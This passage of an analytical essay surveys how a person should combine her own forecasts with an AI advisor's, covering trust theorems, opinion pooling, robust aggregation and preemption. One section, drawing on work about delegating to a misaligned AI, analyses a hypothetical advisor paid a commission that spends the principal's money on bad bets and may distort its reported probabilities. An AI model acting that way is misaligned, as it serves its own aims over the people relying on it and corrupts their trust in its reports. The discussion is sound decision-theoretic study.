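Most of the gain comes from listening to Alice at all. The correction adds a little more, and changes the principal's decision only at prices between 25 and 35 cents or between 70 and 75 cents. At 72 cents, for example, Alice would buy on 60 days and make $1.80 in total. The principal would buy only on the ten days when Alice is certain, and make $2.80. If the principal had kept her original estimate of 40%, she would never have bought at that price.

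The principal expects to do at least as well with the third probability as with the second, since she could always have copied Alice and departs from Alice's number only where she expects to gain. Under Reflection the two probabilities are the same, and her own view adds nothing. The equivalence theorem compares only the first two rows, because it concerns whether she would hand over the decision before hearing Alice's number. Once she has heard it, she can do better than hand over the decision if she really knows how Alice's forecasts turn out. This doesn't show whether real people improve on an advisor's number when they adjust it.

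### One domain and shared aims

This holds even if Alice isn't modest and is completely certain of her own standing as a forecaster. Dorst and colleagues give a similar case in which an expert with no doubt about itself assigns a claim 60%, and a principal who trusts it on that claim should move to 50%. The principal can trust the expert without adopting its probability because the trust covers only that one question.

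One can defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow, as they put it, but not about whether to throw out the bananas one bought last weekend. One limits Total Trust to a domain by applying it only to quantities that the answer to a particular question determines. For Alice, the question is whether it will rain. Suppose someone offers a contract on rain for 72 cents that is void unless Alice's forecast is 75%. Alice would accept it, but the principal would expect to lose 2 cents. The contract falls outside the domain in which the principal trusts Alice, because it depends on her forecast as well as on the weather. If the trust had to cover such contracts, only Reflection would be strong enough. For an expert with no self-doubt, trusting it about everything is equivalent to adopting its probabilities about everything.

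The theory of limited trust is less complete than the theory of general trust. Dorst and colleagues proved the link with accuracy for each quantity separately, but they only conjecture the link with decisions within a domain. Their results also assume a finite number of possibilities. More importantly, a principal can't use the theory to find where an advisor's domain ends. Scott Alexander rejected the AI forecasts because, in effect, he thought the treaty lay outside the systems' domain. It is coherent to trust a system about inflation figures and not about an unprecedented treaty, but Alexander can't tell from coherence alone whether he drew the line in the right place.

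All the arguments from decisions also assume that the expert, when it chooses, wants what the principal wants. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, drop this assumption and consider delegation to an AI with its own aims. They prove that a principal willing to delegate every decision must regard the agent as almost perfectly aligned with her. If she learned exactly what it believed and wanted, she would have to come to share its preferences between any two courses of action.

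Delegating a limited range of decisions requires much less. Suppose the seller pays Alice 10 cents for each rain contract she buys with the principal's money. At a price of 80 cents, Alice now buys whenever her forecast is 75% or more, and over the 200 days she spends $48 of the principal's money to win $45. The principal would have bought nothing at that price, so she no longer wants Alice to decide at every price. But if prices are again equally likely to be anything up to $1, the principal earns an average of 11.3 cents a day by delegating to the bribed Alice, against 8.0 cents by deciding for herself. Herrmann and colleagues conclude more generally that an accurate enough agent can be worth delegating to despite considerable misalignment, as when people pay a financial advisor whose fees they resent.

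Delegating decisions to a capable AI adds a complication, because the AI may have options that people lack or get into situations that people would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The principal then has to compare how well she would handle her own problems with how well the AI would handle different and perhaps worse ones. Most of this difficulty goes away if she only asks for a forecast and keeps the decision. Alice's commission can't make the principal buy a contract, though it might still affect the probability Alice reports.

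### Advisors far more capable than people

Some of the best-known statements about deferring to AI concern superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum entry *Principle of epistemic deference* paraphrases it as the claim that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. The principle, which the entry calls a heuristic, is much looser than Total Trust.

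Bostrom's premise compares overall accuracy. As in the example of the expert that scored 0.165 against 0.24, a principal can expect an advisor to be more accurate than she is and still want to correct it when it reports 90%. Getting from the premise to Total Trust requires the further assumption that the system is more accurate on every proper score. Copying its probabilities also requires that the principal has nothing left to correct. The principle also leaves out the system's goals, which matter little if it can be relied on to report its actual probabilities, but a great deal if "deferring" means letting it act.

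Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of epistemic efficiency is more precise. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but we shouldn't expect to be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led us to predict the error would be available to it too, and it would already have corrected for it. The page's main comparison is with the prices of heavily traded shares. These can be badly wrong, and fall sharply when the mistake is discovered, but almost nobody can reliably predict the fall a month ahead.

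The strength of this condition depends on when the principal tries to predict the error. If she can't predict one even after hearing the estimate, then on hearing t she must expect the truth to be t on average. That is Reflection within the domain, which is stronger than Total Trust. Alice fails it, since a principal who hears 75% can predict that the figure is 5 points too high. If the principal only has to be unable to predict an error before hearing the estimate, the condition is too weak, because the anti-expert satisfies it. The anti-expert gives A either 20% or 80%, with equal chances, so its average estimate is 50%, the same as the principal's probability. She therefore expects no error in either direction, although she knows the estimate will be wrong. Yudkowsky's argument supports the stronger reading, because the system could correct any bias that shows up in its own estimates.

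The argument assumes that the system has access to whatever the principal would use to correct it. Arbital acknowledges that efficiency requires an agent able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a person or institution uses. This condition covers methods and hypotheses better than private facts. If the principal has read drafts that the system hasn't, she may be able to predict the direction of its error however intelligent it is. Efficiency, like Lindley's probability calibration, therefore depends on the listener. In Arbital's chess example, an ordinary player should take a program's odd-looking move as a sign that the move is good, but a grandmaster with hours to think might have found a real mistake, at least when the page was written.

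In the discussion below the page, one commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence need an assumption as strong as efficiency, because systems that are better than people in only some ways already raise most of the same problems. In reply, someone concedes that writers often assume efficiency where a weaker property would do. The objection seems right for a principal using today's systems, since she may be able to predict some of an advisor's errors, such as a habit of hedging, but not the others.

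The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has tried to state a related idea mathematically. It studies hypothetical algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever partial calculations they are given. For example, suppose the quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any of the digits are calculated, the sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5, or 90. The first digit is 5, so when the algorithm is given it, the estimate should rise to 90.5. The second is 4, which should bring the estimate back to 90. ARC's principle of unpredictable errors is that such an algorithm should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. When its estimate is 90.5 and it has not yet been given the second digit, its best guess at its next estimate should also be 90.5.

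ARC's principle concerns one reasoner and its own errors, while Total Trust relates two reasoners. An advisor could satisfy ARC's principle perfectly and still make errors that a principal with private evidence could predict. But ARC's principle also addresses limited computation. An ideal Bayesian would know every digit of a square root, but the systems that people consult are uncertain partly because they haven't finished computing the answer. The theorems about Total Trust don't address that kind of uncertainty.

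The principle has also been hard to make precise. One version requires the algorithm's estimate of its own later estimate to equal its present one, but an algorithm could meet this requirement by recognizing such questions and repeating its present answer. Another version requires the algorithm's errors to average out over a range of problems and to be uncorrelated with each of the simpler estimates it draws on. ARC showed that even for quite natural problems, the usual statistical method of combining two easily computed estimates in this way can be as hard as 3SAT, a logic problem with no known fast algorithm. ARC has not found a version it considers satisfactory. This somewhat weakens the argument for efficiency, because a system might have every method a human could use to correct it and still be unable to combine them all in the time available.

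These results leave open when one reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another. The researcher Abram Demski takes up this question in *Abram Demski*, a description of his research program. He models both reasoners as logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as more computation becomes available. A logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. Demski uses one inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

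The human inductor has to learn from experience whether the AI's beliefs are worth adopting, because the AI is a separate inductor and not a later stage of the human one. Demski warns that this is harder to learn about an intelligent agent than about other parts of nature, because an intelligent agent can break patterns that would otherwise have held.

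## Can a fixed averaging rule replace a model of the advisor?

Bayesian updating and Total Trust both depend on what the principal believes about the advisor, such as how much it has read and how often it fails. A principal without firm beliefs about the advisor may prefer to combine the two probabilities with a fixed formula, a method statisticians call opinion pooling. The most familiar version averages them, so 20% and 2% give 11%.

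Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three families of formula. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

A geometric pool raises each forecaster's probability for every outcome to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The weights are constants that add up to 1, and the more competent forecaster may get the larger one. For a yes-or-no question, the pool is a weighted average of the forecasters' log-odds. With equal weights, forecasts of 20% and 2% have log-odds of −1.39 and −3.89, which average to −2.64, a probability of 6.7%.

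A multiplicative pool multiplies the probabilities without weights, applies a fixed adjustment to each outcome, and then rescales. In the simplest version, which Easwaran and colleagues call Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), the adjustment is the same for every outcome and cancels out. Odds of 1/4 times odds of 1/49 then give odds of 1/196, or a probability of about 0.5%.

| Way of combining 20% and 2% | Result | Evidence it suits |
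|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 11% | One forecaster has read the evidence correctly, and it is a toss-up which |
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 6.7% | Both have the same evidence and interpret it differently |
| Simple multiplicative pool | 0.5% | Their evidence is separate and the base rate is 50% |
| Bayes' rule, separate evidence | 4.4% | Their evidence is separate and the base rate is 10% |
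| Bayes' rule, nested evidence | 2% | The advisor has all the principal's evidence |

Dietrich and List show how to choose the adjustment in a multiplicative pool. If neither forecaster has found any evidence, both will report the base rate, and the pool should return it too. For two forecasters, this means dividing by each outcome's base rate, which gives the 4.4% from Bayes' rule. A correctly adjusted multiplicative pool is therefore the Bayesian calculation for separate evidence, and the principal can't use it without estimating the base rate.

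None of the rules that treat both forecasters alike can produce 2%, because they would give the same answer if the principal had said 2% and the advisor 20%. To reach 2%, she has to know that the advisor has her evidence and that she doesn't have the advisor's.

The linear pool can also be interpreted using Genest and Schervish's rule, which says the principal should move her forecast by a fixed multiple of the difference between the advisor's report and the report she expected. If she expected the advisor to report her own 20%, the advisor reports 2%, and the multiple is one half, she ends at 11%. She is treating the advisor as someone who knows what she knows but overreacts to everything else by a factor of two. That could be true of some advisors, but it is a model of the advisor, and she would need a reason to believe it.

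### Requirements for a pooling rule

Much of the literature compares rules by the requirements a good one should meet. One of these, eventwise independence, is that the pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities people give that event. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the treaty, a weaker agreement, and nothing. The principal gives them 20%, 40% and 40%, and the advisor gives them 2%, 18% and 80%. An equal-weight linear pool gives the treaty 11%, as before, but a geometric pool gives it 7.0%. If the principal changes her probabilities for the other two outcomes to 70% and 10%, the geometric pool gives the treaty 9.0%, even though neither person's probability for the treaty has changed.

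Unanimity requires that when everyone has the same opinions, the pooled opinions must be the same too. Linear and geometric pools combine two forecasts of 20% into 20%. The simple multiplicative pool gives 5.9%, and the multiplicative pool adjusted for the base rate gives 36%, as in the earlier marble example.

External Bayesianity requires a pooling rule to give the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the two governments announce that they have begun drafting a treaty, and everyone agrees that this has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the principal pools linearly first, the pooled forecast rises from 11% to 55%. If she and the advisor update first, they reach 71% and 17%, and the average is 44%. The geometric pool gives 42% either way. Dietrich and List point out that someone who controlled the timing of the announcement could manipulate a group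 that used a linear pool.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that if there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity for every set of opinions people might hold. Their theorems used a slightly different form of unanimity, which requires that an event everyone gives zero probability gets zero. With only two outcomes the result fails, because the geometric pool also satisfies both requirements. The theorem therefore applies to a principal who distinguishes between a treaty, a weaker agreement and no agreement, but not to one who asks only whether there will be a treaty.

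The weights in these linear pools must also be the same for every event, which is awkward for a principal who trusts the advisor more on some questions than on others. If she gives the advisor a weight of 0.9 on the treaty and 0.5 on the other two outcomes, her original figures produce 3.8%, 29% and 60%. These add up to 92.8% rather than 100%, so they are not valid probabilities.

Genest showed in 1984 that geometric pools satisfy unanimity and external Bayesianity. Other rules do too, since the weights may vary with the opinions in certain systematic ways. Further axioms single out geometric pools, but they are technical, and Dietrich and List don't find them compelling in their own right. When there are three or more outcomes, the only rules that satisfy all three requirements are those that always adopt the same person's opinions. Bayes' rule prescribes such a rule for nested evidence,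 where the principal should adopt the advisor's number every time.

Dietrich and List's own theorem concerns evidence that only one person receives. They require the pooled result to be the same whether that person updates on the evidence before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards. Only multiplicative pools satisfy this, provided nobody gives any outcome a probability of zero. If the principal alone learns something with a likelihood ratio of 10, a multiplicative pool raises the combined odds by a factor of 10, but an equal-weight geometric pool raises them by a factor of only about 3.2.

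The axioms are persuasive in different circumstances. If several climate experts have each found separate evidence that takes them from a low starting point to 90%, the group should be more than 90% confident, so the unanimity axiom gives the wrong answer. If they have all read the same reports, the group should stay at 90%. A principal therefore can't choose between the axioms without deciding how the evidence overlaps, which is the judgment she hoped to avoid. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure for a group whose members each deserve a say. But that justification doesn't help a principal who only wants to know whether there will be a treaty, because she doesn't owe an AI system an equal say in her opinions.

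### Deferring to two forecasters at once

Averaging is also hard to combine with trust. Suppose advisors A and B will each say either 2% or 20%. The principal plans to adopt either one's number if she hears it alone, and their shared number if they agree. If A says 2%, she believes 2%, and she stays there if B also says 2%. Her probability after hearing A must be an average of the probabilities she could have after hearing B as well, so she must also end at 2% if B says 20%. But she would also adopt B's 20% if she heard it alone, so by the same reasoning she must end at 20% whenever B says 20%, even if A says 2%. She can't do both, so she can carry out her plans only if she is certain that A won't say 2% when B says 20%.

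The example is adapted from the philosopher Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, who proves a general result. No coherent set of probabilities meets all four of these conditions:

- She is not certain that A and B will agree.
- If she learns only that A's forecast is a, her probability is a.
- If she learns only that B's forecast is b, her probability is b.
- If she learns both, her probability is αa + βb, where α and β are fixed positive weights that add up to 1.

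To prove this, suppose A's forecast is a. Her probability is then a, which must equal her expected probability after hearing B, so a = αa + βE(B | A = a). Hence E(B | A = a) = a, meaning she expects B's forecast to match A's on average. Likewise, E(A | B = b) = b. Together, these imply that E(AB), E(A²) and E(B²) are all equal. Then E[(A − B)²] = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0, so A and B never differ.

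Weatherson notes that Richard Bradley proved the same result independently. Easwaran and colleagues cite earlier work by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, from 1995, on the conflict between averaging and Bayesian conditioning. Gallow adds that the principal may be one of the two forecasters. If she trusts the 20% she would reach by studying the evidence, and would also adopt the advisor's number if she heard nothing else, she can't coherently plan to move halfway, or a fixed nine-tenths of the way, from her number to the advisor's.

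This result does not apply to the weighted averages in earlier sections, because the principal did not adopt the advisor's number. She thought there was a 20% chance that the advisor's report was uninformative, so she moved to 5.6% on hearing 2%. Averaging can be coherent for someone who thinks at least one of the forecasts needs correcting.

Letting the weights depend on the forecasts does not solve the problem, because the example with 2% and 20% relied only on what she would do when A and B agreed. Gallow suspects that the mistake is planning to defer to each of two experts individually. He suggests that evidence about both may permit her to defer to neither, or that she may have to rank them and follow A whatever B says. Wroński and Gyenis (2024) extend the impossibility to a larger class of pooling rules in *How to serve two epistemic masters*. They also investigate ways out, including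 rules whose result can lie outside the range of the forecasts.

When two forecasters have separate evidence, someone who uses Bayes' rule can defer to each of them individually and still be coherent, because she doesn't average their forecasts. Suppose both are like the calibrated forecaster in the earlier example, who gives 2% to half of all questions and 18% to the other half, with a base rate of 10%, and that their evidence is conditionally independent. Someone who hears 18% from one of them should believe 18%. If she then hears 18% from the other, she should move to 30%, and if she hears 2%, she should drop to 3.9%. Weighted by how likely she is to end up at each, 30% and 3.9% average to the 18% she believed after the first forecast.

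### When agreement should strengthen belief

Easwaran and colleagues' case for Upco, a multiplicative rule, begins with an example from David Christensen. A doctor who is 97% confident that she has worked out the right dose of a drug asks an equally qualified colleague, who is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging the two figures would lower her confidence to 96.5%, but surely the colleague's answer should reassure her. Upco raises her confidence to 99.9%. In another case, two people watch a horse race and each is 80% confident that horse A won. When they compare notes, Upco raises each person's confidence to 94%.

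To support these intuitions, they argue that if the other spectator is more likely to report 80% when horse A has won than when it has lost, the report is evidence that A won. Evidence for a claim raises one's probability for it, whatever that probability was before. A linear pool can't allow for this, because an average never lies outside the range of its inputs.

Averaging forecasts one at a time also makes the result depend on their order. Easwaran and colleagues imagine someone whose forecast is 30% and who meets two others, at 50% and 80%. If she splits the difference with each in turn, she ends at 60% when she meets the person at 80% last and 52.5% when she meets that person first. Averaging all three forecasts at once gives 53.3%. Multiplying odds gives the same answer in any order.

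Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a rule of thumb and accept that it can go wrong. It fails in the treaty case unless one adjusts for the base rate, because plain Upco counts two forecasts of 20% as evidence against an event that happens one time in ten.

Weatherson argues against pooling more broadly. He distinguishes three uses: as a replacement for Bayesian updating on what experts say, as a test of whether someone's prior beliefs about experts are reasonable, and as a quick approximation. Against the first use, he argues that a listener can infer an expert's evidence from the number the expert reports. In his example, an urn holds equal numbers of black and white marbles, and two experts with separately filled jars both say 80%. The listener can infer that each jar holds eight white marbles out of ten, and ordinary updating on those marbles takes her to 94%. To stay at 80%, she would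 have to give up Bayesian updating on marbles as well as on experts. Because the 94% comes from reasonable prior beliefs, agreement with a pooling rule is also a poor test of whether priors are reasonable.

Pooling is a better approximation if one knows something about how much the experts' evidence overlaps. A short formula came close to Weatherson's exact answers by mixing a geometric pool, which he uses for shared evidence, with a multiplicative pool for separate evidence, weighted by how independent the experts are. With the multiplicative pool adjusted for the 10% base rate, an equal mixture would give the treaty a 5.5% chance.

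He also considers a case where one of two experts is better informed, but the listener doesn't know which. One expert sees a jar of 20 marbles, and the other sees it after someone has removed ten that are known not to be the marked one. The listener should then nearly always side with whichever expert is further from the base rate of 50%. If one says 50% and the other 80%, she should believe 79.8%, whereas an average would give 65%. A strong opinion usually reflects strong evidence, and a forecaster near the base rate has probably seen less. By this reasoning, the treaty advisor's forecast should count for more than the principal's, because in log-odds the advisor's 2% is about twice as far from the base rate as the principal's 20%.

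### Why averages are underconfident

Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ is not itself calibrated, as long as more than one of them has a positive weight. For example, suppose the two forecasters who say either 2% or 18% answer 1,000 questions, of which 100 turn out yes. We would expect these results:

| The two forecasts | Questions | Events | Share that happen | Linear pool |
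|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% and 18% | 268 | 81 | 30.2% | 18% |
| 18% and 2% | 464 | 18 | 3.9% | 10% |
| 2% and 2% | 268 | 1 | 0.4% | 2% |

The averages run from 2% to 18%, while the frequencies run from 0.4% to 30%. The Brier score is 0.084 for either forecaster alone, 0.081 for the average and 0.075 for someone who uses the frequencies. Averaging therefore captures only about a third of the improvement the second forecaster could provide.

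The reason is close to Gallow's proof. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let A and B be calibrated forecasts, and let M be their average. Then

Cov(Y, M) − Var(M) = ¼ E[(A − B)²]

Here Cov(Y, M), the covariance, measures how far outcomes rise and fall with the forecast, and Var(M), the variance, measures how much the forecast varies. For a calibrated forecast the two are equal. For an average, the covariance is larger if A and B ever disagree, so on the whole outcomes vary more than the average implies. The gap grows as the forecasters disagree more.

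The usual remedy is to move the average away from the base rate, which forecasters call extremizing. How well this works depends on the scale. In the middle row of the table, the average is exactly the 10% base rate, so extremizing can't bring it down to 3.9%. In the treaty example, the average of 20% and 2% is 11%, slightly above the base rate, and doubling its distance from the base rate gives 12%, even further from the Bayesian 4.4%.

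Log-odds work much better. The geometric pool of 20% and 2% has log-odds of −2.64, which is 0.44 below the base rate's −2.20. Doubling that distance gives log-odds of −3.08, or a probability of 4.4%. Doubling is always correct for two calibrated forecasters with separate evidence, because it turns the geometric pool into the adjusted multiplicative one. If they share all their evidence, the right factor is 1, which leaves the geometric pool unchanged.

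No single factor suits both situations. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) prove this in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* for forecasts of a numerical quantity, when the experts' signals are either all the same or all independent and the person combining them can't tell which. Their best factors approach √3 as the number of experts grows. Some researchers also multiply the log-odds of language models' forecasts by √3, but that scales the distance from 50% in log-odds, while the theorem concerns distance from the base rate on the ordinary scale. The theorem also assumes that the individual forecasts are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging may already have corrected them, and pushing the average outward would undo that improvement. Either this or shared evidence could explain why the √3 correction slightly worsened the averaged forecasts of language models in the test described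 earlier.

### Guarantees without a model

If no rule is right for all evidence, a principal could choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) studies someone who hears two forecasts and knows neither the base rate nor what the forecasters have seen. Her regret is the amount by which her expected Brier score exceeds that of an imaginary expert who knows everything both forecasters know and how their evidence was generated. This equals the average squared difference between her forecast and the expert's. The aim is a rule that keeps regret low for every way the evidence could be generated within a given class.

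If there is no restriction on how the forecasters' information is related, no rule can guarantee a better result than ignoring them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the event is that they match. One forecaster sees the first coin, and the other sees the second. Both say 50%, though together they know the answer. Anyone who hears only their forecasts can do no better than say 50%, for a regret of 0.25. Always saying 50%, without consulting any forecasters, guarantees a regret no higher than that.

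If one forecaster has all the other's evidence, but the principal doesn't know which one, a linear pool can have a regret of 0.0625. This happens when one forecaster knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the answer. A rule that gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100% reduces the worst case to 0.0225, and no rule can do better. Following the more extreme forecast, which resembles Weatherson's advice, can have a regret of at least 0.071. It does badly when the less informed forecaster says 20% and the better informed one, having found evidence on the other side, says 70%. That is unusual in Weatherson's jars, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

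For two forecasters with separate evidence, Arieli and colleagues propose multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds of a guessed base rate, which is the average of the two forecasts. For the treaty, the guess is 11% and the result is 4.0%, close to the 4.4% that someone who knew the base rate would get. The rule's worst-case regret is 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* presents computed rules that come very close to that limit.

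This suits a principal who can't inspect the evidence and has no confidence in her base rate. The base rate matters a great deal for something as new as the treaty. If she and the advisor had separate evidence, the combined forecast for the treaty would be 8.8% with a base rate of 5%, and 2.0% with a base rate of 20%.

But the guarantee is loose. A regret of 0.026 allows forecasts that are typically 16 percentage points from the ideal ones, which is too large an error for the guarantee to be much use when the forecasts are 2% and 20%. In the thousand-question example, someone who ignored both forecasters and always said 10% would have a regret of only 0.015. The rule does much better than its guarantee there, with a regret of 0.004, but when both forecasts are 18%, it still gives 18% when the right answer is 30%. Without an independent estimate of the base rate, she can't tell whether 18%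 is above or below it.

More forecasters make this worse. If ten forecasters with separate evidence all say 20%, the probability of the event is 99.7% when the base rate is 10%, but 0.2% when the base rate is 30%. Arieli and colleagues prove that as the number of such forecasters grows, the lowest regret she can guarantee approaches 0.25, so in the worst case she might as well say 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden allow more varied evidence and measure success differently, by the share of the possible improvement over the base rate that a rule is guaranteed to capture. With two forecasters, the guarantee is 50% for trusting one at random, 70.6% for averaging their forecasts, and 76.0% for moving that average further from a known base rate. These guarantees require, roughly, that each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before. This condition can fail when forecasters have separate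 evidence about rare events. In the thousand questions, one forecaster improves the Brier score by 0.0064 and the second by a further 0.0088, and averaging captures only 62% of the total improvement. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) also reports empirical evidence against judging rules by a ratio of this kind.

Arieli and colleagues assume that pooled evidence could in principle settle the question, but a treaty's outcome also depends on luck, and the evidence often shows only whether conditions are favorable. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) allow for luck in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* and find that the earlier rules they tested then have worst-case regrets above 0.03. Their own rule, a linear formula in log-odds, keeps worst-case regret to 0.0255, and they prove that no rule can get below 0.0234.

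They also show that the principal can avoid any regret if she knows how often each forecaster gives each probability and that one of them has all the other's evidence. She can tell from the spread of their forecasts which one is better informed, and follow that one. If she knows nothing about how their evidence is related, those frequencies don't help, and the lowest regret she can guarantee is still 0.25.

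## Should the principal keep any weight on her own reasons?

An averaging rule always gives the principal's own forecast some weight. Some philosophers think her forecast should have none once she has recognized an authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this view, known as preemption, for authorities that tell people what to do, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. On her account, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for or against a claim rather than being weighed alongside them.

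The main argument for preemption concerns accuracy:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than the principal.
2. If she always adopts the authority's answer, she will be right as often as the authority.
3. If she sometimes keeps her own answer when they disagree, she will be right less often than the authority.
4. So she does best by always adopting the authority's answer.

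Suppose the advisor gets 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right, the principal gets 70 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those. If she keeps her own answer on a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will get 85 right, five fewer than if she always followed the advisor.

Jennifer Lackey and other defenders of the total evidence view reply that an expert's testimony is one more piece of evidence, to be weighed with everything else one knows. A standard example is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's judgment has replaced all the patient's reasons, the patient seems to have none left for refusing. Zagzebski and Adam Elga answer that the patient should be more confident that nobody needs 4,000 pills than that her doctor is reliable, so she should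 stop treating the doctor as an authority. That seems right, but she can reach this conclusion only by using what she knows about pills.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend an intermediate view that keeps preemption but explains it as a case of ordinary doubt. Learning that an authority has judged the question gives the principal reason to distrust her own handling of the evidence, and this distrust deprives her reasons of their force. She can still use them for other purposes, such as deciding whether the advisor is an authority. This explanation works best for an advisor that reasons better than she does. But even if she doubts her own reasoning, she can't conclude from this that the advisor has seen the drafts she has read.

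### Preemption by machines

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems qualify as epistemic authorities, which are sources better placed than their users to find out the truth. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts against Boisseau's criticism. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they think a system might be both an expert and a scientific instrument. The accuracy argument requires only that the advisor is right more often than the principal, so it doesn't depend on what we call the advisor.

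Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human experts. A system with an impressive record may look infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. It doesn't hesitate or show the other signs that a human expert has reached the limits of her knowledge. And if it gives no reasons, a user who sets aside her own has none left. This last objection applies less to FutureSearch, which returned a page of reasons, than to a program that classifies X-rays.

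Lange proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but the user defers when none of the four conditions applies. Scott Alexander could have invoked the first condition when he rejected the forecasts for the treaty, and perhaps the fourth, since he had read an unpublished draft. But the conditions only determine when he should stop deferring, not what he should believe instead. A principal who doesn't defer shouldn't necessarily stay at 20%, since Bayes' rule still took her down to 3% when the drafts were her only private evidence.

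### When a worse forecaster can help

The third premise of the accuracy argument is true of someone who overrules the advisor at random. Each time she overrules it, she gains a right answer or loses one, so overruling raises her score if she is right in more than half of those cases. In the example, she would be right in only 7 of 34, or 21%. But suppose she overrules it on just five questions, where she knows something the advisor hasn't seen, and is right on four. She would get 93 right, three more than the advisor.

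Defenders of preemption can reply that if she can reliably spot the advisor's mistakes on those five questions, it was never an authority on them. This makes the premise true by definition, but she still has to work out which questions the advisor is an authority on, and she needs her own reasons to do that.

The premise is weaker still when the answers are probabilities. In the example, the advisor is right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the principal agrees with it and 79% when she doesn't. If she always adopts the advisor's verdict but is 95% confident when she agrees and 79% confident when she doesn't, her Brier score is 0.084, against 0.090 if she is always 90% confident. Her opinion improves the forecast even though she is a much worse forecaster than the advisor and never overrules it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a real case in which an AI system was the weaker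 forecaster. It was less accurate than the consensus on prediction markets, but its forecasts still contained information that the market price lacked.

Her opinion helps here because her mistakes are independent of the advisor's. If the advisor had already taken account of everything behind her opinion, it would be just as reliable when she disagreed as when she agreed. Her reasons would then make no difference once she had heard the report:

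P(event | report, her reasons) = P(event | report)

This is preemption stated in terms of probability, and it holds when the advisor has all of the principal's information. So in that case, a principal who follows the total evidence view and uses Bayes' rule will also adopt the advisor's number. The two views differ in practice only if preemption requires her to ignore evidence that the advisor doesn't have.

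### Do people improve AI forecasts by adjusting them?

A principal who can tell when she knows better should adjust the forecast, but most people seem bad at telling. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. These were mostly yes-or-no judgments about existing facts, not forecasts. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases it was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and in 13% the person was right and the AI was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where only they were right.

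In 100 typical cases, people overruled the AI about 24 times and were right in about 10 of them, or 43%. They needed to be right half the time to match the AI, and 43% is not much better than the 38% they would have got by overruling it in randomly chosen disagreements. They got 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements right, and would have got 21 right by always following the AI. These are averages, and in some of the datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone. Explanations didn't reliably help. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the AI explained its judgment than when it didn't.

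Berger and colleagues suggest that the person and the AI should answer separately, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer should settle any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But on the same averages, it gets about 21 of the 34 disagreements right, which makes it only about as accurate as always following the AI.

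Researchers had seen the same pattern before. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). Forecasting research from that year was more encouraging. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied 991 people who could consult assistants built on GPT-4-Turbo, and concluded that such assistants improve human forecasts. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes a related study in which human input improved the models' forecasts by 17 to 28%, though averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better. The individual models of the time were poor forecasters, so people probably had more to add then than they do now.

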